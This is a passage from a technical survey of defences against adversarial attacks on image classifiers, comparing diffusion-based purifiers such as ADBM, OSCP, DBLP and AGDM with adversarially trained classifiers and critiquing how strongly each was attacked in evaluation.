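To find δ, ADBM adds the noise, makes a one-step estimate of the clean image and passes that estimate to a classifier with fixed weights. PGD then adjusts δ to raise the classification loss, taking three steps of size 8/255 within a budget of 8/255. ADBM then trains the diffusion model on the loss above, without the classifier.

Each update draws one noise level and one set of noise, and uses them in both the attack and the training step. If they were redrawn during the attack, it would need expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over many random draws and so multiplies the computation. Fixing them gives the training attack the same advantage as the attacker in the ADDT experiments who knows the random draws.

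An ablation on CIFAR-10 shows that this choice matters. The table gives robust accuracy averaged over three types of attack.

| Attacks used in training | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (DiffPure) | 49.1% |
| Without the classifier | 50.1% |
| Noise level not fixed | 50.2% |
| Noise not fixed | 50.2% |
| ADBM | 53.5% |

Leaving out any one of the three ingredients removes most of the gain. ADDT's ablation also showed no benefit from perturbations chosen without a classifier.

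Fine-tuning took 30,000 updates, about a tenth of the original training. Each update sampled T between 100 and 200, so the model trained only on noise levels that a purifier might use.

### What the theory guarantees

*ADBM* proves a bound for purification with a single DDIM step. If the training loss is at most L, then on average over the noise:

‖ purified image − clean image ‖² ≤ [ (1 − α_T) · T / α_T ] · L

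With T = 100 and α_T = 0.90, the factor is about 11. Unlike Nie and colleagues' bound, this one has no term for the size of the attack, so a loss of zero would mean perfect purification.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the loss is small for the attack used against the purifier, which may not resemble the three-step attacks used in training. The loss also cannot reach zero in general, because different combinations of image, attack and noise can produce the same noisy image.

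A second theorem states that, with infinitely many denoising steps, ADBM is more likely than DiffPure to return a clean image. The proof assumes that the forward and reverse processes follow the same distribution. It also derives each probability only up to a constant, then subtracts one from the other without showing that the constants match. The theorem does not quantify the advantage, and the main experiments use only five steps.

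### Results against DiffPure and robust classifiers

The main tests used PGD+EOT with 200 steps, 20 runs per step and gradients through the whole purifier, and were repeated three times on 512 images. Both purifiers added noise for 100 steps on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 150 steps on the larger datasets, then removed it in five DDIM steps. The robust classifiers, trained only on l-infinity attacks, were tested with AutoAttack.

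ADBM also trained only on l-infinity attacks, so the l1 and l2 columns measure protection against types of attack it didn't see in training. An l1 budget limits the sum of the sizes of all the changes. It was 12 for the small images and 75 for ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. The l2 budget was 1 for the small images and 2 for ImageNet-100.

| Dataset (l-infinity budget) | System | Standard accuracy | l-infinity | l1 | l2 |
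|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | Robust classifier | 93.3% | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |
| | DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| | ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| SVHN (8/255) | Robust classifier | 95.6% | 64.0% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| | DiffPure | 93.9% | 39.7% | 46.1% | 63.3% |
| | ADBM | 93.5% | 47.9% | 51.2% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet-100 (4/255) | Robust classifier | 79.5% | 50.3% | 3.9% | 23.8% |
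| | DiffPure | 77.3% | 22.2% | 55.5% | 58.4% |
| | ADBM | 79.5% | 25.2% | 58.6% | 61.3% |

Against l-infinity attacks, ADBM beats DiffPure by 3.0 to 8.2 points (H − P) but trails the adversarially trained classifier by 16 to 25 points (H − A). On Tiny-ImageNet, ADBM's 29.3% was nine points below the best robust classifier. Against l1 and l2 attacks, ADBM leads the classifier by at least 34 points on the three datasets in the table, and on Tiny-ImageNet by about 26 points for l1 and 11 for l2. In the table, DiffPure has a similar lead, so nearly all of ADBM's lead comes from purification itself. Adversarially training the purifier adds two to five points.

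The CIFAR-10 gain also depends on which DiffPure settings are used as the baseline. With the slower DDPM sampler and 100 denoising steps, DiffPure had 45.83% robust accuracy, two points below ADBM. The five-step version reached 47.85% when it added noise for 130 steps instead of 100, although its standard accuracy fell to 89.84%. ADBM may therefore improve standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about two points at the same robustness.

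Attacks that only queried the system, or that were transferred from an undefended classifier, had almost no effect on ADBM. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 90.4% and 91.5% under four such attacks, compared with 76.3% to 90.3% for the robust classifier. DiffPure was within a percentage point of ADBM on each. Randomness again hampers the query-based attacks, so these figures overstate the robustness of both purifiers.

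### New classifiers and fewer steps

ADBM's gain carries over fairly well to classifiers that were not used to train it. The table compares a purifier trained with a WideResNet-70-16 to one trained with the classifier being tested, both under l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Classifier under test | DiffPure | ADBM, trained with another classifier | ADBM, trained with this one |
|---|---|---|---|
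| WideResNet-28-10 | 42.4% | 45.1% | 45.3% |
| Vision transformer | 25.0% | 28.9% | 30.9% |

With the transformer, about two thirds of the gain remained. The WideResNet-28-10 gained only three points in either case, about half the gain in the main CIFAR-10 test.

The number of denoising steps made little difference. ADBM kept 47.7% accuracy under attack with five steps, 47.7% with two and 45.7% with one, while DiffPure kept between 42.2% and 43.0%. A single step takes 0.06 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a consumer graphics card, compared with 4.4 seconds for 100 steps. Using one step also makes the attack much easier to run properly. The full test of the original DiffPure needs 400,000 runs of the diffusion network per image, while a one-step purifier needs 4,000. ADBM's one-step gain of 2.7 points over DiffPure is therefore the least likely to come from poor gradients in the attack.

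### An independent re-test

Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *FlowPure*, tested ADBM and DiffPure with the DiffHammer attack and got the opposite order. They also tested two purifiers of their own. One learns a direct path from attacked images to clean ones, with no added noise:

x_s = (1 − s) · x_attacked + s · x_clean

A network learns to predict the clean image minus the attacked one, and purification follows this direction from s = 0 to s = 1. The other version, like DiffPure, adds Gaussian noise and then removes it, and its training includes no attacks.

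The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with a standard WideResNet-28-10, averaged over ten purifications of each image.

| Purifier | Standard accuracy | PGD on the classifier alone | DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.99% | 89.10% | 40.64% |
| ADBM | 91.93% | 89.08% | 32.35% |
| FlowPure, attacked to clean | 96.00% | 92.23% | 1.17% |
| FlowPure, Gaussian noise | 89.60% | 88.81% | 43.12% |

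ADBM was eight points less robust than DiffPure here, and on CIFAR-100 its robust accuracy was 7.13%, compared with 15.87% for DiffPure. Differences in the settings may explain part of this. ADBM had higher standard accuracy and lower robust accuracy, the same pattern DiffPure shows when DDIM replaces DDPM. Kassis and colleagues also found errors in the DiffHammer code. But ADBM's advantage clearly does not hold under every reasonable change to the test.

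The direct path shows that a purifier gains little from learning to reverse attacks if it adds no randomness. It worked better than any other purifier when the attacker ignored it, but failed almost completely when the attacker took it into account. The noisy version, which had never trained on an attack, was the most robust of the four. ADBM differs from the direct path by adding noise and by training on attacks that pass through its own estimate, and the comparison suggests that the noise contributes more.

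### OSCP

One Step Control Purification (OSCP) applies adversarial training to a much faster kind of diffusion model. In *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation*, Lei, Yam and colleagues (2024) started from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works on compressed representations of images. They distilled it into a consistency model, which goes from any point on the denoising path to the end in one step.

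Ordinary distillation trains the model to give the same answer from two neighbouring points on a path. OSCP adds an attack δ to the noise in the image's code z:

z_t = √α_t · z + √(1 − α_t) · (ε + δ)

A ten-step PGD attack finds the δ that makes a fixed ResNet-50 mislabel the decoded image. Its gradients pass through the decoder and the classifier but, unlike ADBM's, not through the purifier. A second loss with a small weight pulls the output towards the clean image's code.

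Training multiplies the attack by √(1 − α_t), but noising an attacked image at test time multiplies the attack by √α_t. At low noise levels, the model therefore trains on weaker attacks than it receives at test time.

At test time, OSCP also extracts an edge map from the input image and uses it to guide the denoising and preserve shapes. Purifying an ImageNet image takes about 0.1 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for DiffPure in the same study.

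With a ResNet-50 at 4/255, Lei and colleagues report 77.63% standard accuracy, 73.89% under 100-step PGD and 74.19% under AutoAttack. The best robust classifier in their table, a much larger network, kept 59.64%, and DiffPure scored 73.02%. The hybrid therefore seems to beat adversarial training alone by a wide margin and diffusion purification alone by a narrow one.

DiffPure's score of 73.02% points to a problem with the attack. Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure using exact gradients, with the same type of classifier and the same budget, and measured 22% on 100 images. Even the original paper, which used weaker gradients, reported only 40.93%. The higher score is what one would expect if the attack targeted the classifier and ignored the purifier, and OSCP's score very likely has the same cause.

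The running time also suggests this. A 100-step attack through the purifier needs at least 100 purifications per image, which take ten seconds. Attacking the 10,000 test images one at a time would therefore take about 28 hours, but the evaluation took three.

Lei and colleagues also tried Diff-PGD, a ten-step attack that uses a diffusion model, with a budget of 8/255. OSCP kept 59.0% accuracy and DiffPure 53.8%. This attack is still too weak to be conclusive, because DiffPure kept more than twice as much accuracy as it did in the exact-gradient test at half the budget. Lei and colleagues did not average gradients over several runs, reasoning that the consistency model is deterministic. But purification begins by adding random noise, so the whole system is random unless the operator fixes the seed, which an attacker could then learn.

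An attack through the whole of OSCP should be practical, because the encoder, the one-step model and the decoder all have usable gradients, and only the edge detector would need a smooth replacement. Until someone runs this attack, the 74% result is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who knows about the purifier.

Even in these tests, the adversarial part of the training added little:

| Edge guidance | Adversarial distillation | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
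|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 75.0% | 72.4% |
| No | Yes | 74.0% | 72.6% |
| Yes | No | 77.0% | 73.2% |
| Yes | Yes | 76.8% | 75.0% |

The gains of 0.2 and 1.8 points come from 500 images and could both be due to chance.

### DBLP

*Diffusion Bridge Distillation for Purification* (DBLP; Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah, August 2025) combines OSCP's one-step model with ADBM's path. It replaces OSCP's noisy code with ADBM's formula for u_t, applied to codes instead of pixels. At t = T, the attack then has the same weight in training as at test time, which removes the mismatch in OSCP. DBLP also combines edge maps from several levels of blur, and its reported time is about 0.2 seconds per image.

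The formula works only if T is a moderate noise level. Every attack term contains α_T, which is close to zero at the end of the full diffusion process. ADBM keeps T between 100 and 200, but Huang and colleagues draw their training steps from almost the entire process. If T is the end of that process, the attack nearly vanishes from the training input at the lower noise levels, where purification happens.

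On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, they report these results:

| Attack | Budget | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | 4/255 | 78.2% | 75.6% |
| AutoAttack | 4/255 | 78.0% | 74.8% |
| PGD, 200 steps | 8/255 | 77.4% | 74.2% |

They do not say whether the gradients passed through the purifier. Doubling both the budget and the number of steps lowered robust accuracy by only 1.4 points, which suggests that they did not, since an attack that exploited the purifier should have gained far more. As with OSCP, a full attack is feasible but missing, so the scores mainly measure robustness to an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

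The same table lists DiffPure at 42.88% and 44.39%, which gives DBLP an apparent lead of more than 30 points. But DiffPure's scores come from attacks that did account for the purifier, at least approximately, so the lead is probably due more to differences in the attacks than in the defences.

On CIFAR-10, DBLP's reported robust accuracy is 58.4% against l-infinity attacks, 64.4% against l1 and 59.4% against l2. The table's rows for ADBM and DiffPure repeat the full-gradient results from *ADBM*, but it is unclear whether DBLP was tested with the same attack. Even if it was, its l-infinity score is 12 points below that of the best robust classifier in the table.

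The ablation shows more clearly what the bridge adds, because all versions were evaluated with the same test. Robust accuracy was 65.1% without distillation, 73.5% with ordinary distillation, which uses no attacks, and 75.6% with the bridge. Most of the improvement came from ordinary distillation, and the adversarial part added 2.1 points.

### The missing test with a robust classifier

No published result for OSCP, ADBM or DBLP pairs the purifier with a robust classifier. Lei and colleagues call OSCP a hybrid because its training uses attacks, but they test it with standard classifiers, as the ADBM and DBLP papers do with their methods. Robust classifiers appear in the tables only as competing defenses.

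Existing results give little reason to expect that adding ADBM to an adversarially trained classifier would improve robustness to l-infinity attacks. DiffPure lowered the AWP classifier's robust accuracy by eight points in the test by Wang and colleagues, and ADBM's advantage over DiffPure on CIFAR-10 is less than eight points even in its developers' own results. The combination could help more against l1 and l2 attacks, where classifiers trained on l-infinity attacks are weak and the purifier is strong.

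## Guiding the diffusion model with an adversarially trained network

ADDT and ADBM make a diffusion purifier more robust by retraining it. The adversarial guided diffusion model (AGDM) instead leaves the diffusion model and the classifier unchanged and adds an adversarially trained network that steers each denoising step. Lin, Tao and colleagues presented it in *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, the follow-up to AToP. In their CIFAR-10 tests, AGDM beat DiffPure by 17 points under PGD+EOT and roughly matched robust classifiers of the same size. But they did not test the steering network alone or replace it with a standard one, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from adversarial training.

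### How pixel guidance brings the attack back

Guidance keeps the denoised image close to the input, so that the purifier is less likely to change its class. GDMP, the best-known example, changes the ordinary denoising step to:

x_(t−1) ~ N( μ − s Σ ∇D(x_t, x′_t), Σ )

Here μ and Σ are the mean and variance of the step without guidance, x_t is the image being purified, and x′_t is the attacked input with noise added to match step t. D measures the distance between x_t and x′_t, and s sets the strength of the guidance.

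The trouble is that the only image available to steer towards is the attacked one. If D is the squared pixel distance, then:

−∇D = 2 (x′_t − x_t), where x′_t = √α_t · (x + δ) + √(1 − α_t) · ε

The guidance therefore adds 2sΣ√α_t · δ, a small multiple of the adversarial perturbation, to the image at every step. GDMP takes 36 denoising steps in each of its four rounds, so it does this 144 times.

*Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced GDMP, warned that setting s too high would preserve the attack. *MimicDiffusion* (2023) goes further, arguing that the guidance gradient contains the attack, which deflects the denoising path. It therefore imitates the path the diffusion model would take from a clean image.

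Lee and Kim's re-test of GDMP, covered earlier, supports the argument. Robust accuracy under PGD+EOT was 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% with guidance by pixel distance (mean squared error, MSE), and 6.88% with guidance by structural similarity (SSIM).

BPDA, the attack used in GDMP's original evaluation, did not reveal this effect. Accuracy under BPDA was 75.23% without guidance, 75.59% with MSE guidance and 74.02% with SSIM guidance. BPDA skips the purifier's gradients, so it gives the attacker no information about how to exploit the guidance.

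### The guided step in AGDM

AGDM compares the images by their latent representations, the features that the auxiliary network computes from them. Its denoising step is:

x_(t−1) ~ N( μ + s Σ ∇log p_φ(y | x_t) − s Σ ∇D( f_φ(x′), f_φ(x_t) ), Σ )

Here x′ is the attacked input, f_φ gives the auxiliary network's features, and p_φ gives its class probabilities. The first guidance term makes the image look more like class y, and the second keeps its features close to those of the input. Lin, Tao and colleagues derive the two terms from Bayes' rule:

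p(x_t | x_(t+1), y, x′) ∝ p(x_t | x_(t+1)) · p(y | x_t) · p(x′ | x_t)

The first factor is the ordinary denoising step. The other two become the guidance terms when the method takes the gradient of their logarithms and replaces log p(x′ | x_t) with −D. The derivation assumes that y and x′ are independent given x_t. This is only approximately true, because an attacked photograph of a ship still looks like a ship, so it reveals the class even when noise hides it in x_t.

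The guidance also requires a label y, but the algorithm's only input is the attacked image, and a defender does not know the correct label. At test time, y would therefore have to be an estimate, most naturally the auxiliary network's own prediction. The guidance would then push the image towards the predicted class even if the prediction was wrong.

The auxiliary network's training has the same form as TRADES. In simplified notation, and without the terms that concern the purifier, its loss is:

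L = CE( f_φ(x), y ) + λ · KL( f_φ(x), f_φ(x′) )

The cross-entropy term trains the network to label clean images, and the KL term penalises differences between its outputs for a clean image and an attacked copy. Lin, Tao and colleagues set λ to 6. AToP computed its classification loss on attacked images, which they say can lower standard accuracy. AGDM uses clean images for that loss and attacked ones only in the KL term, which lets developers adjust the balance between standard and robust accuracy. AGDM's training also avoids running the whole denoising process, which was too slow for AToP.

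This design needs adversarial training because an attack that barely changes the pixels can completely change a standard network's features. Guidance by a standard network might therefore steer the image towards the wrong class. An adversarially trained network's features should change much less. Work on image generation had already tried guidance by adversarially trained classifiers, on the grounds that their gradients are more informative than those of standard classifiers.

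According to the abstract, AGDM's guidance "does not explicitly involve adversarial perturbations". That is true of the pixels, but f_φ(x′) still depends on the attack. Robust networks also fail on many attacked images. The TRADES classifiers in the earlier hybrid tests mislabelled nearly half, and AGDM's guidance could help the attacker on such images.

### Results under PGD+EOT

Lin, Tao and colleagues followed Lee and Kim's test settings, with t\* = 100 on CIFAR-10 and 75 on ImageNet. The table also includes Lee and Kim's purifier, which doesn't use adversarial training. It adds and removes noise in eight rounds, with little noise in the early rounds and more in the last two, and combines the predictions from ten such runs. The last column gives results for the best robust classifier with the same architecture in Lee and Kim's comparison, tested with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and PGD on ImageNet.

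| Test | DiffPure | Lee and Kim's purifier | AGDM | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255, WideResNet-28-10 | 46.84% | 55.82% | 64.06% | 63.38% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255, WideResNet-70-16 | 51.13% | 56.88% | 66.41% | 66.56% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5, WideResNet-28-10 | 79.45% | 83.59% | 85.55% | 78.80% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5, WideResNet-70-16 | 82.97% | 83.75% | 85.94% | 82.32% |
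| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255, ResNet-50 | 38.71% | 42.15% | 45.90% | 39.11% |

On CIFAR-10, AGDM improves robust accuracy against l-infinity attacks by 15 to 17 points over DiffPure, far more than ADDT or ADBM does, and standard accuracy hardly changes. But with the smaller classifier, Lee and Kim's purifier gets about half of that gain just by scheduling the noise differently and combining several runs. AGDM beats that purifier by 8 to 10 points against l-infinity attacks and by about two points against l2 attacks.

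AGDM also does better than the hybrids that put a purifier in front of a robust classifier. The best hybrid in Lee and Kim's test scored 58.24%. If the attacks were equally strong, a robust network would be more useful as a guide during denoising than as the classifier afterwards.

The comparison with robust classifiers depends on which ones are included. Lin, Tao and colleagues conclude that AGDM beats every other method when each is judged by its worse result across the two attacks. With the smaller network, its l-infinity lead is 0.7 points, which could easily be due to chance with 512 test images. Their AutoAttack table lists robust classifiers at 70.69% and 71.07%, more than four points above AGDM's best l-infinity result under PGD+EOT. Against l2 attacks, the best robust classifier in their tables scores 83.68%, which cuts AGDM's lead to about two points.

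The ImageNet result may overstate AGDM's robustness. Lee and Kim's settings use only 20 attack steps on ImageNet, and DiffPure's accuracy under them is 38.71%, far above the 22% that Du and colleagues measured with exact gradients. If a stronger attack lowered AGDM's accuracy by as much, AGDM would fall well below the robust classifier. AGDM's standard accuracy was 68.75%, compared with 71.48% for DiffPure.

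### AutoAttack and unseen attacks

Under AutoAttack, AGDM scored 78.12% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 14 points more than under PGD+EOT, though the AutoAttack result used t\* = 70. On CIFAR-100 it scored 46.09%, compared with 42.19% for DiffPure. This is about seven points above the 38.77% and 39.18% that RobustBench lists for robust WideResNet-28-10 classifiers, but the paper has no PGD+EOT result for CIFAR-100. If AGDM's score were 14 points lower under that attack, as on CIFAR-10, it would be about seven points below those classifiers.

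The tests on unseen attacks used a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with t\* = 125:

| Defence | Standard accuracy | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 1.0 | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |
| AGDM | 89.3% | 78.1% | 79.6% | 59.4% |

AGDM gained 8.1 points against l-infinity attacks, 8.7 against l2 and 4.4 against spatial attacks. It also beat AToP's published results in the same test by three to seven points. The gains are broader than those of an ordinary adversarially trained classifier, which suggests that the guidance preserves the content of the image in general. However, the l-infinity and l2 figures come from AutoAttack, which often overstates the robustness of diffusion purifiers.

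The abstract reports an improvement of up to 7.30 points in average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the closest average in the tables is 7.07 points, the mean of the three gains above. Averages are also a poor measure of robustness when one attack is much weaker than another, since an attacker can use the stronger one.

### Where the robustness comes from

Lin, Tao and colleagues compare three kinds of purifier under AutoAttack:

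| Purifier | CIFAR-10, l-infinity | CIFAR-10, l2 | CIFAR-100, l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance (DiffPure) | 71.03% | 78.58% | 42.19% |
| Classifier guidance (COUP) | 73.05% | 83.13% | 40.62% |
| Robust guidance (AGDM) | 78.12% | 86.84% | 46.09% |

COUP comes from *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024). AGDM beats COUP, which uses an ordinary guide instead of a robust one, by four to five and a half points. The difference between the two rows does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because COUP also skips the initial noise and starts denoising the attacked image directly. Its developers found that this change alone improved robustness.

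A second comparison, under PGD+EOT, is between AGDM and GDMP. Lin, Tao and colleagues write that GDMP's guidance raises standard accuracy by 3.43 points and lowers robust accuracy by 22.78. Both numbers come from comparing GDMP with DiffPure, but the two methods differ in more than guidance. The first number also relies on a standard accuracy of 93.50% for GDMP, whereas Lee and Kim measured 89.96%. When Lee and Kim tested GDMP with and without its pixel guidance (MSE), the guidance raised standard accuracy by 2.3 points and lowered robust accuracy by 14.4. Pixel guidance therefore still lowers robust accuracy, but by less than Lin, Tao and colleagues suggest.

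The best evidence that adversarial training matters comes from varying λ. As λ increased, robust accuracy rose and standard accuracy fell, which one would expect if the auxiliary network's robustness carried over to the purifier. This test used AutoAttack with an l2 budget of 0.5, so it does not show how large the effect is under a stronger attack.

Two results are missing. The first is AGDM's result with an auxiliary network of the same architecture trained without attacks, evaluated at the same noise level and under the same attack. The difference would measure what adversarial training adds to the guidance. The second is the auxiliary network's own robust accuracy as a classifier, which is the proper value of A for this hybrid. If the network alone scored 53%, like the weaker TRADES classifier in the earlier tests, AGDM's 64.06% would be an improvement on both parts. If it scored 65%,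 the diffusion model would add computing time without improving robust accuracy.

### Attacking the guidance

The attacked image affects AGDM's output both as the starting point for the noise and through f_φ(x′), which enters every denoising step. A full attack has to account for both effects. The guidance is itself a gradient, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives of the auxiliary network, which common software computes only when configured to do so. A program that omits them still runs normally, but the attack then treats the guidance as fixed.

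Lin, Tao and colleagues describe their PGD+EOT test as an attack with full gradients. Those gradients still may not include the guidance, because the full-gradient attacks on GDMP that Kassis and colleagues corrected had left out the gradient path through GDMP's guidance.

The running time also raises doubts about the attack. Testing AGDM against one type of attack on 512 images took about 13.8 hours on four A5000 graphics cards, or 55 card-hours. Lee and Kim needed almost ten days on one faster A100 card for a 200-step attack that back-propagated through 30 runs of the diffusion network. At that rate, 55 hours would cover about seven runs, or fewer with the guidance included. If the two figures describe similar tests, the attack on AGDM used a very short copy of the purifier. Attacks that used very short copies were weak against DiffPure, although a seven-run copy gave the strongest attack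 that Lee and Kim tried on their own purifier.

An attack would need much less compute if it didn't use the diffusion model to find adversarial images. The attacker could find images that fool both the auxiliary network and the final classifier, then submit them to AGDM. This needs only ordinary gradients through two small networks, and similar transferred images were enough to remove SODEF's apparent gain.

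## Using the diffusion model to supply training data and features

All the hybrids described so far run a purifier or a guided diffusion model on every test image. A developer can instead use the diffusion model only while training a robust classifier. The best classifiers trained this way keep about 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 8/255, 15 points more than NADD, a recent purifier tested with a standard classifier. Purifiers still have an advantage when nobody can retrain the classifier, and against some types of attack that its training did not cover.

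### Training on generated images

Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images starts to fall while the training loss is still improving. More training images reduce the problem, and a diffusion model can generate as many as the developer wants.

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) turned this into the standard recipe. Their diffusion model, EDM, generates an image of a requested class, so every image comes with a label. For a set of one million, they generated five million images and kept the 20% of each class that a standard classifier scored highest. For larger sets, up to 50 million, they kept every image. They then ran TRADES on batches in which 20% to 30% of the images were real. Each epoch covered 50,000 images regardless of how many had been generated, so a larger generated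 set did not make an epoch slower.

Their WideResNet-70-16 reached 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with 93.25% standard accuracy. The previous best without extra real images was 66.11%, with 88.74% standard accuracy. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 34.64% to 42.67%.

The earlier record also used generated images, but from an older diffusion model. With one million images and the same network, batch size and number of training epochs, switching from that model to EDM raised robust accuracy from 60.73% to 63.96% and standard accuracy from 87.33% to 91.43%. Some of that gain may come from more reliable labels, because the older model did not generate images by class.

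The CIFAR-10 diffusion model was trained on the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier, so the images it generates add no new real-world data. They mainly keep the classifier from memorising its training set. The gain can be much larger when the diffusion model is trained on more real images. On Tiny-ImageNet, robust accuracy was 21.56% without generated images and 23.40% with images from a diffusion model trained on Tiny-ImageNet alone. Images from a model trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.30%.

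### Progress since 2023

| Classifier | Generated images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 50 million | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The 2024 result comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks of eight sizes on generated sets of different sizes and quality, then fitted a formula to the loss. For perfect training images it is:

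loss = A / N^a + B / D^b + E

N is the number of weights in the network, and D is the number of training images. A, B, a and b are fitted constants, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited network size and data. The fit showed that earlier networks were too large for their training sets. A network with less than a third of the weights, trained with the same compute, beat the 2023 record by almost a point.

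The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations. This is up to a billion times as many as the 73.71% network took, which was more than 10²¹.

To see why a limit might exist, Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. If people would get all the other test images right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. Three people are a small sample, but the result suggests that no defence should aim for 100% at this budget. The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because the attack had hidden the object or made it look like another class. Without these images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49%.

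The 75.28% model on RobustBench, mentioned at the start, adds an operation called MeanSparse to the network from Bartoldson and colleagues. It does not hold the record, because RobustBench now also lists an attack using BPDA that lowers its accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the same network without MeanSparse.

In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97%, and 44.07% on CIFAR-100, by replacing the WideResNet with a vision transformer (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*). RobustBench lists neither result, and the October 2026 survey *Lipschitz Thinking* still gives the 2024 network as the state of the art.

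Transformers usually overfit small datasets, so they depend heavily on generated images. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer on different mixtures of real and generated images and attacked it with 40-step PGD. Its accuracy under attack was 56.85% after training on real images only and 73.77% when nine tenths of the images were generated. This gain is probably larger than usual because Wu and colleagues did not stop training early to limit overfitting.

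The record also took a lot of training. The smaller transformer had 71.31% robust accuracy after 2,000 passes and 72.52% after 6,000. The network that reached 74.97% trained for 10,000 passes, which would take about 43 hours at the reported speed on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

### Diffusion features as a training target

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, also use what the diffusion model computes internally. To remove noise from a picture, the model has to represent what the picture shows, and these internal features can serve as a target for the classifier's own features. Their method, diffusion representation alignment (DRA), adds one term to the adversarial training loss:

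L = L_AT − λ · cos( P(h(x′)), d(x_t, y) )

L_AT is the TRADES loss, and h(x′) is the classifier's features for an attacked image x′. The target, d(x_t, y), comes from the middle of a frozen diffusion model, which receives a slightly noisy copy x_t of the clean image and its correct label y. P is a small network that translates between the two sets of features. The cosine is 1 when the two feature vectors point in the same direction. λ is 1.2.

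The classifier therefore learns to extract features from an attacked image that are similar to those the diffusion model extracts from the clean image. After training, the developer discards P and the diffusion model, so classification takes no extra time. Training takes about 4% longer on CIFAR-10 and 13% longer on ImageNet.

#### How robust the features are

Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the frozen diffusion features, without using adversarial examples. They fixed the noise during testing so that randomness could not hide a weakness. The classifier resisted small perturbations better than a standard network, but it was not competitive with adversarial training at larger ones. Attacks also changed the diffusion features less than they changed a standard network's features, and the attacks on diffusion features relied less on fine detail.

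In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) had earlier trained classification layers on frozen diffusion features without adversarial training. One version, which adds random noise at test time, had a reported accuracy of 46.0% under AutoAttack. When Huang and colleagues averaged the attack's gradients over that noise, accuracy fell to 17.3%. The features are useful for training a robust classifier but are not a defence by themselves.

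Robust accuracy depends on which model's features serve as the target. Without any target it was 63.35%, and diffusion features raised it to 64.09%. Huang and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier on noisy images, using the same architecture as the diffusion model's encoder, but using its features as the target lowered robust accuracy to 62.62%. Neither noisy inputs nor knowledge of the class can therefore explain the gain from diffusion features. Three widely used general-purpose vision models, DINOv3, MAE and CLIP, were even worse targets, and training collapsed within a few passes.

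#### Separate and joint gains

The ImageNet experiments test features and generated images separately and together. Both networks started from DINOv3's weights, and the budget was 4/255.

| Training | ConvNeXt-B, standard | ConvNeXt-B, robust | ViT-B/16, standard | ViT-B/16, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 71.91% | 49.40% | 73.75% | 51.62% |
| With diffusion features | 74.53% | 51.77% | 76.23% | 52.95% |
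| With 4 million generated images | 74.40% | 54.34% | 74.67% | 54.88% |
| With both | 76.30% | 56.42% | 76.86% | 55.53% |

For ConvNeXt-B, the features add 2.4 points of robust accuracy and the generated images add 4.9. Using both adds 7.0, nearly the sum of the separate gains. For the transformer, adding the features to the generated images raises robust accuracy by only 0.7 points, but standard accuracy by 2.2.

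On CIFAR-10, the features improve robust accuracy less as the number of generated images grows. The gain was 2.4 points with no generated images, 0.7 with one million and 0.6 with 20 million, although the first figure comes from a different WideResNet. The best result with the features was 72.03% robust and 95.13% standard accuracy, using a transformer and 50 million images. The same transformer reached 71.31% robust accuracy without the features, but Wu and colleagues got 72.52% just by training it for longer. Nobody has yet reported testing the features on their larger network.

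The features help more against attacks that the classifier did not train on. With one million generated images, the features added 2.5 points against l2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, compared with 0.7 points against l-infinity attacks. On ImageNet, generated images alone lowered the transformer's accuracy at an l2 budget of 2 from 53.26% to 50.75%, and adding the features raised it to 55.81%.

Huang and colleagues suggest that generated images and diffusion features work differently. They counted how many directions in feature space a classifier needed to keep 99% of its standard accuracy on CIFAR-10. With ordinary adversarial training, it needed 14. Adding generated images reduced this to 11, while adding diffusion features instead raised it to 42. Generated images seem to produce a simpler representation and diffusion features a richer one. With both, however, the classifier needed only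 15, so the images may limit how much the features can contribute.

### NADD

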